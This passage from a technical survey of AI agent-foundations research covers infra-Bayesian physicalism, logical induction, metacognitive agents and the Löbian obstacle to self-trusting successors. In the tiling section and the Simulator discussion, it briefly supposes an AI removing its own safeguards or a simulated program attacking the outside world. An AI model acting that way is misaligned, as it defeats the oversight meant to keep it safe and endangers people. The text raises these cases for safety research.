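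Another reader blamed the worst-case rule. Random interference usually makes things worse because most surroundings are in good order, but it improves a situation that somebody has deliberately made terrible. For example, on a test with five options per question, guessing scores 20 per cent, which is better than deliberately picking wrong answers. The reader proposed that Murphy should push outcomes towards what pure disorder would produce, rather than towards the worst. Nobody in the discussion worked out whether infra-Bayesian theorems would still hold after this change.

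### A transform that can rule computations out

Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the principle by developing the repair that Kosoy and Appel had set aside. Ogren credits Kosoy with the mathematics, which she had sketched earlier. His conservative bridge transform has three steps:

1. Take the liberal transform Br(Ξ) and keep only its maximal contributions, those in which no weight can move to a larger α, and nobody can add weight, without leaving Br(Ξ). In these, the physical state reveals as little about the programs as the belief permits.
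2. Apply every substitution of outputs to each of these contributions, keeping α and φ fixed and discarding weight wherever the new outputs are not in α.
3. Add the averages, limits and smaller contributions that make the result a closed convex belief of the usual kind.

Kosoy's informal reading is that a program doesn't run unless the belief contains a reason why it must.

In the painful computation example, switching on the computer still determines the output and gives a loss of 1. If the computer stays off, nothing physical depends on the output, so every maximal contribution leaves it undetermined. Murphy can no longer choose a smaller α, and the loss is 0. With the ice cream included, the loss is 0.01 if the computer stays off and 1 if it is switched on, so the agent leaves it off.

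Ogren then states which beliefs about γ and α are acceptable. The true outputs γ must be in α, and if physics leaves several outputs open, the belief must allow each of them to be the true one. An agent therefore can't be certain that 7 × 9 = 63 in a universe where nothing depends on the answer. The conservative transform always produces an acceptable belief, once one drops the physical states, and it can produce every acceptable belief. Some of these beliefs imply that a given program is not running, which beliefs produced by the liberal transform can never do.

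Combining acceptable beliefs by intersection or weighted averaging gives another acceptable belief. Also, if the output of one program determines whether a second program runs, the universe must run the first program too, at least in part. Ogren calls these properties weak evidence that the definition is natural.

### What the revision costs

Making a belief more precise should only remove possibilities. This holds for the liberal transform but not for the conservative one. Ogren's counterexample has one physical state and a program that outputs 1 or 2. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that the program is certainly not running. If the agent instead knows that the output is 1, it concludes that the program is certainly running, a possibility the vaguer belief had excluded.

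The same thing happens with finer physical detail. In the earlier example of a lamp that stays off whatever the program outputs, the conservative transform implies that the program isn't running. But a more detailed description might include a chip inside the lamp that stores the output, in which case the program is running. The liberal transform leaves open the possibility of such a connection, while the conservative transform assumes there is none unless one is known.

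Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle still reflects something true about learning. An agent can learn that a program is running, but it can't confidently learn that one isn't. This limits what anyone can guarantee across a class of environments. The agent in the example leaves the computer off because the transform assumes that nothing else runs the painful computation, which no experiment could establish.

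An agent whose loss penalizes some computations may also avoid finding things out. Alignment researchers call the creation of suffering minds inside a simulation "mindcrime". Ogren sees an advantage in a physicalist agent trying to narrow down the answer by rough reasoning before it runs a detailed simulation of someone in pain. But he accepts that this caution could interfere with learning, and suggests that the agent might have to disregard what happens on one trusted computer. That exception would allow mindcrime on that computer, which the loss was meant to prevent.

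Under the revision, selfish agents also no longer judge their situation only by their best-off copy. Physicalism still lacks a learning theory, which Ogren calls the biggest remaining hole, because nobody has defined regret for a physicalist agent in a way that makes learning possible. He also wants a list of properties that only one bridge transform could satisfy. Without such a list, the choice between the two transforms depends on which defect seems worse.

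### Should values attach to computations?

Ontology identification is the problem of finding what an agent's values refer to in its learned model of the world. Kosoy told a reader of the 2021 article that the theory solves this problem by asserting that pairs of γ and α are the correct ontology and by providing ways to translate other ontologies into it.

A critic could fairly reply that this assumes the answer, because somebody still has to say which computations amount to a diamond or a happy person. The method for diamonds treats gaps in the designers' theory of physics as Knightian uncertainty, and another reader asked for evidence that this turns a rough theory into the right loss. The construction gives a possible way to write down such a loss, but no theorem shows that it would match what the designers meant by "diamond".

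Defining the loss on physical states instead would bring back bridge rules. A participant in a later discussion pointed out that, under quantum theory, the expected loss would also depend on which ontology one chose and which collection of worlds one took to be real. Someone who thinks a real diamond matters more than a simulated one will find these difficulties worth facing, because a loss defined on computations can't express that preference.

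A related dispute is about how much copies count. In the 2021 theory, a second run of the same experience adds no value. A reader who thought that copies should count in full objected that discounting them makes variety a goal in itself. An AI with such values would create the best possible life once, then the second best, and so on down to lives barely worth living, instead of filling the universe with copies of the best ones. The critic of monotonicity replied that he would prefer the varied universe. He noted that if copies counted in full, his own argument would fail, but infra-Bayesian physicalism would need reworking.

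### Are people physicalists?

In 2021, Kosoy and Appel found it most plausible to respond that humans are Cartesian agents living in a physicalist universe. Our ancestors had no need to think of themselves as programs that the universe runs, and people took many centuries to stop treating the mind as metaphysically special. A Cartesian agent might add a theory of its own experience to its physics, for example one that predicts which of several copies it will turn out to be. It could then dread a particular future in a way that the monotonicity principle forbids. Kosoy later mentioned "transcartesian" agents as one possible way to explain or avoid the principle.

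However, she also conjectured that all sufficiently advanced minds converge on one general type, and infra-Bayesian physicalism was her best guess at what that type is. If that is right, people might come to reason as physicalists after thinking about it for long enough. Ogren argues that the theory must contain some truth because it was designed to remove the observer's privileged place and turned out to help with several other problems, including values about unobserved things and evidence from one's own existence. He speculates that AI systems may come to behave like physicalist agents.

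The theory solves several problems at once, which counts in its favour but is little evidence of how people or trained AI systems actually reason. That question matters for alignment because an AI that infers a person's values has to assume something about what kind of agent the person is. Ogren's revision makes the question less pressing. Under the conservative transform, a physicalist can want to prevent suffering, so the human wish to do so is no longer evidence that people are Cartesian. But a person who cares which of two identical copies they will become is still hard to describe in physicalist terms.

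### Rewards on hidden states

A Cartesian agent can also care about things it doesn't observe, because its hypotheses can include hidden states of the world and its reward can depend on those states. Ogren acknowledges that researchers have made substantial progress on such agents. Physicalism might be unnecessary if the only aim were to build an AI that cares how many people have malaria.

The 2021 article even shows how to carry this kind of value over into the physicalist theory. The designers supply a program that computes the next hidden state from the current state, the agent's action and whatever else nature does, along with a rule for what the agent observes in each state. A history of hidden states then counts as real if three things hold:

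- the universe runs the agent on the visible part of the history;
- the observations match the hidden states;
- the physical facts settle that the program, applied to each state in the history, outputs the next one.

The agent then calculates its loss from the real histories in the same way as a selfish agent does.

Ogren's main argument for going further is that it makes agents' goals easier to compare. A Cartesian agent's reward ultimately depends on its own actions and observations, even when it passes through hidden states. A robot with a camera and a person with eyes therefore have rewards defined on different spaces, and it takes extra work to define when those rewards are the same. All physicalist losses are functions of γ and α, so two agents have the same goal if they have the same function. Kosoy and Appel likewise expect this to make it easier to transfer a loss from a user to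 an AI.

The comparison is simple only for losses that don't mention the agent. Two selfish agents may follow the same rule, "minimize my own pain", yet have different loss functions of γ and α because each refers to its own source code. An AI that copied a selfish user's rule would therefore care about itself unless it copied the user's loss function instead. The physicalist theory makes this distinction easy to state, which is useful for alignment, but a Cartesian designer could also draw it by specifying the hidden states well enough.

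### Which computations does a quantum universe run?

Quantum mechanics is a hard test for the theory because it gives no ordinary list of physical facts that shows which programs are running. The Born rule gives the probability of each result of any single measurement, but in general no joint distribution covers the results of all possible measurements. Gergely Szücs's *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2024) proposes a way around this problem in a toy model, using the liberal transform.

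The agent in the model consists of a policy and a memory tape. At each step it measures its environment, records the result and takes the action its policy prescribes. The agent and environment together evolve by the ordinary quantum law, and measurements don't collapse the state. A physical state φ lists a result for every measurement anyone could make on the combined system. Given a policy, the agent believes that each measurement obeys the Born rule, but it has Knightian uncertainty about how the results of different measurements are correlated. It also has complete Knightian uncertainty about its own policy. The bridge transform then gives a belief about which sequences of observations the universe runs the agent on.

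Szücs compares this with the Copenhagen interpretation, under which each observation collapses the state and exactly one sequence occurs. Suppose a sequence has Copenhagen probability p. In the physicalist model, the highest probability that the universe runs the agent on this sequence is always 1, for the same reason that the monotonicity principle holds. He therefore studies the highest probability that it does not, which would be 1 − p if the two interpretations agreed exactly. The bounds from his argument are

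1 − √(p(2 − p)) and 1 − p.

If p is 0.0001, the highest probability of absence is at least 0.98, so the agent can almost ignore the sequence. If p is 0.99, that highest probability is at most 0.01, so the universe almost certainly runs the agent on the sequence.

The interpretations differ most between these extremes. In the smallest case, the agent makes one measurement with two equally likely results and then takes one of two actions. The highest probability that the universe doesn't run the agent on a given result is about 0.13, compared with 0.5 under Copenhagen. This is lower because the list of physical facts reveals more about the agent's program than the memory tape does. If two policies differ only in what they do after the first result, someone who reads the tape can tell them apart only when that result occurs, which is half the time. A well-chosen measurement of the agent and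 environment together separates the policies better, with a total variation distance of about 0.87, and the list of physical facts includes the result of that measurement.

The same holds for the second result, so the universe runs the agent on both with a probability of at least 0.73. This makes the theory a kind of many-worlds interpretation, but it assigns probabilities to sets of branches. Szücs suspects that the exact match with the Copenhagen interpretation may return as the number of actions grows. If so, whether a second copy of the agent exists would depend on how many actions the agent has, which would be strange in a theory meant to give observers no special role. Branches can also seem to disappear, because the agent may be more certain that the universe runs it on the start of a history than on any continuation of that history.

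Szücs evaluates choices using the selfish loss, which depends on the best-off copy. If one of the two results has a loss of 1 and the other has a loss of 0, the expected loss is 0.5 under the Copenhagen interpretation and about 0.13 for the physicalist agent. If the first result also determines every later loss, this difference never disappears.

He proves that the two interpretations agree more closely in environments where each observation fully determines the state and the agent can get from any observation to any other with positive probability. As the horizon grows, the lowest achievable loss per step becomes the same under both interpretations, and a policy that is optimal under one is nearly optimal under the other. Under any policy, the average loss over many steps is very unlikely to fall far below the lowest achievable expected loss, so the best-off copy, which the calculation uses,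 has little advantage. The reachability condition excludes traps, as many of the programme's other guarantees do.

In a version of the Wigner's friend thought experiment, the physicalist agent chooses differently from an agent that believes in collapse. A friend in a sealed laboratory measures a particle and takes action A or B. Wigner then measures the whole laboratory. If the friend takes action A whatever she sees, the quantum law implies that Wigner will certainly get the result "plus". If her measurement collapsed the state, he would get "plus" or "minus" with equal probability.

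Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that "plus" has a loss of 0, "minus" has a loss of 10, and any result after action B has a loss of 1. A friend who believes in collapse expects a loss of 5 from action A, so chooses B. A friend who expects the laboratory to follow the quantum law chooses A and has a loss of 0. Szücs finds that the physicalist friend agrees with the second friend.

Kosoy, who by then called the theory Formal Computational Realism, judged that it had passed the test, at least to a first approximation. The model assumes the Born rule instead of deriving it, which makes the test easier to pass. Unlike the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation, which gives the positions of particles a special status, the model doesn't privilege any measurements. It still splits the universe into an agent and an environment, which physicalism was supposed to make unnecessary, although Szücs attributes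 this to the simplicity of the model. Several of the proofs rely on the monotonicity principle, and Ogren lists a quantum treatment without it as a problem for future research.

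## Uncertainty about the results of computations

A physicalist agent has to start with Knightian uncertainty about what its programs output, but the theory doesn't explain how it should learn the outputs. The agent can't run every program. It often has to act before a calculation finishes, so it needs reasonable beliefs about calculations it hasn't done and a way to decide which ones are worth doing.

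*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) introduces the problem with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. Suppose an observer knows which algorithm the computer runs but can't predict its output. One reason might be that the input depends on a coin toss she didn't see. This is empirical uncertainty, because she can't work out how the coin landed just by thinking. Another might be that the computer determines whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and she hasn't done the calculation. This is logical uncertainty, because the answer follows from things she already knows, and she can remove it by calculating. Most real decisions involve both kinds of uncertainty.

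### Why ordinary probability has no room for it

In probability theory, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose it is true. A mathematical truth follows from any statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies B, and B must be at least as probable. If B is false, the same argument applies to its negation. A perfect Bayesian is therefore certain about every digit of π before doing any arithmetic. The statistician I. J. Good recognized this problem in 1950.

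Bayes' rule relies on the same assumption when the hypotheses are programs. To update, an agent needs the probability that each hypothesis assigned to what happened, and calculating it may take more computation than the agent can do.

One repair is to apply the rule about implications only after someone has proved the implication. The observer can then give B a probability of 10 per cent, but can also give it 99 per cent. Requiring beliefs to be right eventually is also not enough. A reasoner that gives every sentence a probability of 0 until it finds a proof, and then switches to 1, would end up believing every theorem, but its probabilities would be useless until then.

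### Beliefs as prices

Garrabrant and colleagues treat each mathematical sentence as a share that pays $1 if true and nothing if false. The reasoner's probability for a sentence is the price at which the reasoner must buy or sell that share. Each day, a slow process of deduction, like a public database of checked proofs, adds some theorems. Traders see that day's prices and all earlier ones, and place orders.

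On each day, a trader's holdings have a value under every assignment of true and false to the sentences that the theorems published so far still allow. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion requires that the market not be exploitable by any trader that can compute its orders in time polynomial in the number of days. Any sequence of prices that meets the criterion is a logical inductor.

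Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $5 and gains 50 cents on every later purchase with certainty. That trader exploits the market, so a logical inductor's price can't stay at 50 cents.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose that neither φ nor ψ has a proof but "φ or ψ" does. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once the proof appears, at least one of φ and ψ is true under every remaining assignment, so the shares are worth at least $10.

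The logical induction criterion relaxes a requirement from an older argument for probability theory, that a rational person's beliefs should never let a bookmaker design bets the person is sure to lose. A bookmaker who knows a theorem the person doesn't can always design such bets, so meeting the original requirement takes knowledge of all mathematics. Logical induction only requires protection against bookmakers with limited computing power.

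### Prices that no trader can beat

The algorithm that meets the criterion requires traders' orders to change continuously as prices change. For example, one trader might order 3 × (0.7 − p) shares of a sentence at price p, and another might order 0.3 − p shares, where a negative order is a sale. Their orders add up to 2.4 − 4p, which is zero at a price of 60 cents. At that price the first trader buys 0.3 shares and the second sells 0.3, so whoever sets the price takes no risk.

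The full algorithm does this for every sentence and trader it has taken into account:

1. It goes through a list of all the efficient traders and includes more of them each day.
2. It limits how much each trader can lose, and scales down the orders of traders further along the list so that their possible losses have a finite total.
3. It adds up their orders to form those of a single "supertrader".
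4. It searches for prices at which the supertrader has essentially nothing to gain from trading.

The supertrader's profits therefore stay bounded. If one of its members made unlimited profits, the supertrader would too, because the others' losses are limited. So no efficient trader exploits the market.

Continuity also protects the algorithm from sentences about its own prices. An example is the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". At a price of 40 cents, the sentence is true and the share is a bargain, while at 60 cents, the sentence is false and the share is worthless. A trader that bought at every price below 50 cents and sold at every other price would trade no matter what price the algorithm set. If the trader's orders change gradually with the price, there is always a price between those at which it buys and those at which it sells where it doesn't trade.

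### Recognizing patterns before the proofs arrive

The provability induction theorem covers any sequence of theorems that a program can write down quickly, however long their proofs are. A logical inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2, with no general proof that it does, and take far longer to run on each successive input. Running it on input n proves that the output for that input is 0, 1 or 2, but the run may finish long after day n. For large enough n, a logical inductor still gives this claim a high probability by day n.

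The proof describes a trader whose profits would have no limit if the price of the current claim dropped below, say, 90 cents infinitely often. The trader buys a share whenever the price is below 90 cents, waits for the claim to be proved, collects $1 and starts again. It never has more than $1 at risk and gains at least 10 cents each time. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

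Another theorem covers sentences with no pattern that an efficient trader could use. If a fraction p of the sentences in a sequence are true, and the fraction is still p in every subsequence that can be picked out efficiently, even with the help of market prices, then the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches p. For example, if the digits of π at certain very remote positions are unpredictable in this sense, the inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that a given one of them is a 7. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader could keep selling these shares at an average profit of about 5 cents each. This trading argument provides a reason for preferring 10 per cent, which the earlier repair did not.

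Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from a reasoner of this kind, and their algorithm has the first 12. One of those 12 is trust in its own future beliefs, which systems that rely only on proofs can't have in a strong form. No computable method could have all 17. For example, a computable reasoner that is logically consistent in the limit can't also become certain of a universal claim after seeing all its instances.

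### An agent that runs programs

*Logical Induction* describes how beliefs about mathematics should develop, regardless of the reasoner's goals. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* instead starts with an agent that has goals. The agent acts on the world and observes it through one interface, and can run any program and observe the output through a second. Kosoy calls this a metacognitive agent. It learns about computations much as it learns about its environment, and the two sets of beliefs can depend on each other.

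In an invented example, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5, and a risky action gives a reward of 1 if a certain program outputs 1 and no reward if it outputs 0. The probability of a 1 ranges from 0.2 to 0.9 in the agent's credal set. The agent can run the program before choosing, but doing so reduces its reward by 0.05.

| Plan | Payoff if the output is 1 | Payoff if the output is 0 | Worst-case expected payoff |
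|---|---|---|---|
| Take the safe action | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Take the risky action | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Run the program, then choose | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

If the chance of a 1 is q, running the program first is worth 0.95q + 0.45(1 − q), or 0.45 + 0.5q, which is 0.55 when q is 0.2. The agent should therefore run it. Only the lower end of the interval affects this choice. If it is below 0.1, the agent does better to take the safe action without running the program, and if it is above 0.9, the agent does better to take the risky action without running it. An agent with complete Knightian uncertainty would never run the program, because in the worst case the output is certain to be 0 and the agent would only lose the fee. A metacognitive agent therefore needs some initial beliefs about mathematics, or some free computing time, before it has a reason to learn more.

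### Priors inside quotation

A belief about the world can refer to programs in a more thorough way. Nobody can compute the Solomonoff prior, but "the world is a random draw from the Solomonoff prior" is a short and exact statement. Kosoy proposes that the agent hold its prior about the world "inside quotation" in this sense. The construction works as follows:

1. The designers write a procedure that would draw a world from the prior if it could consult an oracle about what any program outputs.
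2. Each complete assignment of outputs that the agent considers possible can serve as that oracle. With the oracle in place, the procedure gives a definite probability distribution over worlds.
3. The agent combines these distributions with its beliefs about which assignment is correct, and the result is its belief about the world.

Suppose the prior gives equal weight to two worlds. In one, a lamp lights at noon exactly when program P outputs 1. In the other, the lamp always lights at noon. If the agent puts the chance that P outputs 1 between 0.2 and 0.9, it puts the chance that the lamp will light between 0.6 and 0.95. If it then runs P and gets 0, it lowers the chance that the lamp will light to exactly 0.5, without looking at the lamp.

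A metacognitive agent can include the true world in its hypothesis class even if that world is too complex to simulate, which an ordinary learner can't do. The world only has to be computable, because the agent can consider the hypothesis "the world behaves as this program does" without running the program. Its beliefs about mathematics remain incomplete, since no algorithm can give the outputs of all programs. Imprecise beliefs suit this situation because they let the agent learn a partial law, such as "this program outputs only even numbers", without assuming anything more about the outputs.

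Metacognition also helps an agent plan when there are traps. Running a program seldom does irreversible harm, so an agent that survives long enough can learn most facts about computations by trial and error. It can then use them to approximate the Bayes-optimal policy for its quoted prior, though this may take an enormous amount of computing time. Metacognition doesn't supply the evidence missing in the two-button example, where even an agent that knew all of mathematics would have to guess which button is good.

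*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests starting with the theory of how to learn an automaton, a simple machine that reads symbols and moves between a fixed number of states. For example, checking whether the number of 1s in a string is divisible by three requires an automaton with three states. Known algorithms can identify an unknown automaton using two kinds of query. The first returns what the automaton does with a particular input. The second returns whether a guess about the whole automaton is right and, if it is wrong, an input on which it fails. The number of queries grows only as a fixed power of the automaton's number of states.

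A metacognitive agent can answer the first question by running a program. It can't answer the second directly, but it can rely on its current guess until it makes a wrong prediction, then treat that mistake as the answer. The number of mistakes then has a similar limit. Kosoy asks whether the same approach would work for planning, where the agent would correct its guess when a plan does worse than expected. Real programs are far more varied than automata, so this would be only a first step.

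### Four criticisms of logical induction

Kosoy thinks logical induction may be useful inside a metacognitive agent but isn't enough by itself. Her main criticism is that its guarantee concerns only beliefs, whereas she wants to bound how much utility an agent loses. In an online discussion, she asked why an agent should care whether traders could exploit it if nobody in its environment can make those trades. A defender of logical induction accepted this as a weakness and hoped for a formal link to practical goals. The defender still gave the criterion a lot of credit because it implies so many properties that people want for other reasons.

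The defender also proposed using a logical inductor to make decisions by choosing the action with the highest expected utility, given that the agent takes it. One test case is an agent that only wants a button to be pressed at some time, and can always leave it until tomorrow. The defender argued that the inductor will always give some probability to the button never being pressed if the agent doesn't press it today. Pressing it today makes success almost certain, so the agent eventually presses it. Kosoy wanted a rigorous theorem showing this, and she was sceptical of utility functions that depend on an unlimited future.

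*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) offers a fuller answer. It drops the assumption that agents know every logical fact and covers agents that face decisions repeatedly, including bets on remote digits of π and games against opponents who predict the agents' choices. Roughly, a rational agent must keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis and follow those that deliver the rewards they predict. This ties the standard of rationality to rewards, as Kosoy asked, but requiring an agent to keep testing forever doesn't determine how soon it will do well.

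Kosoy next criticizes the lack of useful learning rates, which Garrabrant and colleagues had already acknowledged. Provability induction ensures that the price of the nth theorem will eventually stay above 90 cents on day n, but that may take an extremely long time. Kosoy attributes part of the problem to logical inductors receiving theorems in a fixed order. An engineer who needs to know whether a bridge will hold runs the stress calculation first instead of waiting for a database of proofs to reach it. One of Garrabrant and colleagues' 17 properties is the ability to concentrate on claims that matter for a decision, and they say their algorithm lacks it.

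Kosoy also objects that logical induction ignores what is computationally feasible. "Logical Induction" calls its own algorithm impractical, but notes that the criterion doesn't depend on one definition of an efficient trader. A designer could admit only traders that finish within, say, n² steps. The resulting inductor would need less computation but would recognize fewer patterns. This partly answers the objection by letting a designer trade accuracy for speed, but it doesn't show that any useful version would be feasible to run.

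Her last criticism is that a logical inductor doesn't use what it learns to improve how it learns. When a method predicts programs unusually well, traders that use it gain influence over prices, but the procedure that sets the prices stays the same. A metacognitive agent could consider hypotheses that contain quoted priors about computations, and Kosoy thinks it could arguably use them to become a better learner. Garrabrant and colleagues don't claim that their algorithm can decide what to think about or how.

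These criticisms compare logical induction, which has a computable construction and proofs of many properties, with metacognitive agents, which Kosoy describes as a research direction. She hasn't yet proved that any such agent meets her standards.

The two sides also disagree about how freely beliefs may change. Someone who sleeps on a problem may wake up with a firmer view without being able to name any new evidence. The defender wanted a theory that can count this change as rational without assuming hidden evidence. Kosoy replied that a metacognitive agent already behaves this way if one looks only at its beliefs about the world, because they shift whenever it learns a program's output. The agent can also learn to trust a program that contains more knowledge than it has, and could imitate another kind of reasoner by running it. The defender pointed out that imitating a reasoner may take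 much more computation than being one. Kosoy agreed that hypotheses made entirely of opaque programs would be slow to learn and use, and suggested combining such programs with parts the agent understands.

### Prediction markets in both theories

Infra-Bayesianism and logical induction may turn out to be closely related. Kosoy's *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction* (2017) extended the principles of logical induction beyond sentences and proofs. Among other cases, her formalism covers reasoning with incomplete models, which later became central to infra-Bayesianism.

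Appel and Kosoy wrote in the forum post *New Paper* (2025) that their work on decision-estimation coefficients established "a tight connection" between the two theories. The connection is the artificial prediction market that supplies their algorithm's estimates. In the comments, Kosoy explained that the market's prices keep any bettor from earning without limit, the same principle that logical induction uses.

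The paper does not establish a full unification. Its bettors bet on what will happen after an action, so the market contains no mathematical sentences and no process that publishes proofs. Appel and Kosoy credit logical induction as one of three sources for the idea of a prediction market. Their result is stronger than logical induction's in one respect, because it holds after any finite number of steps. With 1,000 models, the estimates' total squared error stays below about 12.2 with 99 per cent probability, however long the agent runs. But a logical inductor has to withstand infinitely many traders, whereas Appel and Kosoy's basic algorithm handles finitely many models. They extend it to some infinite classes by covering these with finitely many slightly enlarged models.

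They also note in the announcement that a fuller treatment of logical uncertainty would need metacognition. The shared method is good evidence that a market is a natural way to combine incomplete models. The paper doesn't derive either theory from the other or show how an agent should choose which programs to run.

### Learning mathematics instead of physics

Kosoy has used metacognition to sketch the learning theory that physicalism lacks. Because of traps, no agent can be sure of learning which physical hypothesis is true. Traps don't prevent an agent from learning computable mathematics, provided the side effects of running programs can be ignored. An agent that has learned enough mathematics can also work out a nearly Bayes-optimal policy for its prior about physics. Kosoy therefore proposes requiring a physicalist agent to learn mathematics and to rely on its prior for physics.

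The agent's belief then has two parts. It has a class of hypotheses about what programs output, from which it learns. It also has a fixed physical prior, which gives a belief about which programs the universe runs for each possible assignment of outputs. The agent itself consists of three modules:

- the Simulator runs computations, such as rough simulations of possible plans;
- the Learner decides which computations to run and studies the results;
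- the Controller is connected to the outside world and takes the agent's actions.

During training, the Learner interacts only with the Simulator. At the end, it writes a program that the Controller runs in the world. The Controller can still respond to what it observes, because a good policy under the prior specifies what to do after each observation.

Regret measures how much worse the agent does than if it had known the true mathematical hypothesis from the start. It should shrink towards zero as training time grows. In the two-button example, an agent that presses the button its prior favours has no regret in this sense, even if that button turns out to be the trap, because no calculation could have revealed the trap.

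The Learner needs to randomize. Suppose it is estimating how often a plan succeeds in a million simulated situations but can run only a hundred of them. If it picked them by a fixed rule, Murphy could choose a hypothesis under which those hundred are misleading. Murphy can't do this to a random sample, which has only a small chance of being misleading. But a physicalist agent can't simply ignore small chances, because the universe may run many copies of it. If each of ten million copies has a one-in-a-million chance of being misled, about ten of them will be.

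Kosoy's solution is to judge a randomized policy μ partly by policies that resemble it:

adjusted loss(μ) = min over π of [loss(π) + d(π, μ)],

where d is the total variation distance, taken for the responses from the Simulator that separate the two policies most. If μ is within 0.000001 of a policy with a loss of 0.2, its adjusted loss is at most 0.200001, even if some unlucky copy does terribly.

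The definition also ignores any effects of the Simulator's computations other than their outputs. Kosoy considers this necessary, because an agent that worried about side effects couldn't experiment freely. The ignored effects include suffering in simulated minds, and Ogren noted the same drawback when he considered disregarding events on one trusted computer. Kosoy discusses a different danger, that a program in the Simulator might become an agent and attack the outside world. She thinks this is unlikely during training, because no program in the Simulator then receives outside observations from which it could learn how to attack. After training, the agent does consider the effects of the Controller's program.

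The proposal is still a definition, without a proof that any algorithm satisfies it. The agent doesn't have to learn anything about programs that never halt. How fast it should learn about programs that do halt would depend on how simple the true hypothesis is and how many resources it takes to test. The definition also assumes that beliefs can be separated into beliefs about mathematics and beliefs about physics given mathematics. Kosoy leaves open whether one could relax this assumption.

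## Tiling and embedded agency

At the end of its training, the Learner in Kosoy's proposal writes a program and gives it control. Any agent that can rewrite its own code or build another agent must similarly decide whether to trust its successor. A property tiles if an agent that has it approves of successors that also have it, so the property repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor. The term comes from *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013).

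Tiling matters for safety because a safeguard does little good if the AI later removes it. Tiling isn't good in itself, since an AI with a harmful goal may pass that goal on as well.

The successor is usually meant to be more capable than the original, so the original can't predict everything the successor will do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required the original to base its trust on general facts about how the successor reasons, rather than on a list of its future actions. This requirement is called the Vingean principle, and reasoning about a successor in this way is called Vingean reflection. Both are named after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

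### An agent that acts only on proofs

Suppose an AI runs a power station and must never let the reactor overheat. It takes an action only if it can prove in a formal system T that the action is safe. It now considers switching on a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T.

The AI knows the successor's code, so it can prove that the successor will take only actions that T proves safe. To conclude that these actions will be safe, the AI must also infer "this action is safe" from "T proves that this action is safe", and it must be able to do so for actions it can't foresee.

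The missing step has the form □φ → φ, where □φ means "T proves φ". By Löb's theorem, T proves □φ → φ only if T proves φ.

The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself and amounts to "if T proves ψ, then φ". Logicians can construct such sentences in any system that includes basic arithmetic.

1. Suppose T proves ψ. Then T proves "if T proves ψ, then φ", and it also proves that it proves ψ. Putting the two together, T proves φ.
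2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
3. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. Combined with step 2, this gives a proof in T of □ψ → φ.
4. That is what ψ states, so T proves ψ.
5. T can therefore prove □ψ, and by step 3 it proves φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that a system which proves its own consistency also proves that 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A consistent system therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true.

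The AI in the power station can take the missing step only for actions it has already proved safe. It would therefore have to do all the successor's thinking in advance, which the Vingean principle rules out. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest response is to give each agent a stronger system than its successor's. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₃ can approve a successor that reasons in T₂, which can approve one that reasons in T₁. But each generation is weaker than the one before, and an agent that reasons in T₀ can't approve a successor that also reasons in T₀.

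*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses two ways to construct an endless chain of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. The paper calls these constructions clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor".

It suggests letting the second agent think but not act. The first agent then only has to accept particular conclusions, which is easier than affirming in advance that every future conclusion will be correct. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. Requiring approval makes a successor less useful, since a fast agent would have to wait for a slower one before acting.

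The obstacle also affects standard theories of knowledge and belief. These usually assume that whatever an agent knows is true (□φ → φ for every φ, where □ now means "the agent knows"). If the agent can also form self-referential sentences, and its knowledge obeys the rules used in the proof above, Löb's theorem makes every sentence provable, including contradictions. The same happens for belief if we assume only that the agent never believes a contradiction.

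*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several widely used logics become inconsistent in this way and offers two replacements that don't. It concludes that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy are unsuitable for agents that reason about themselves. Those models remain consistent as long as nobody adds self-referential sentences, so the result limits where they apply but doesn't invalidate their existing uses.

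Another response is to give up proofs. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't prove that any probabilistic agent tiles.

### Self-modification as one more action

With a regret bound, the agent also doesn't need to prove its own soundness. The bound compares the reward from the agent's whole policy, including any changes the agent makes to itself, with the best reward available. The designers prove the bound from outside the system, where they can use ordinary mathematics.

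Suppose the AI in the power station earns a reward of 0.5 per step, and a patch to its code would change this to either 0.6 or 0.4. If the AI can restore the old version, it can try the patch for n steps and then keep whichever version did better. It loses at most 0.1n in reward from the trial, however long it runs afterward. If the patch changed the AI's goals, the trial would reveal that too, because regret is measured by the original reward.

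*Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) suggests a reason to find this natural. An agent that is part of the world has no special relation to its future self, which is just another part of its environment.

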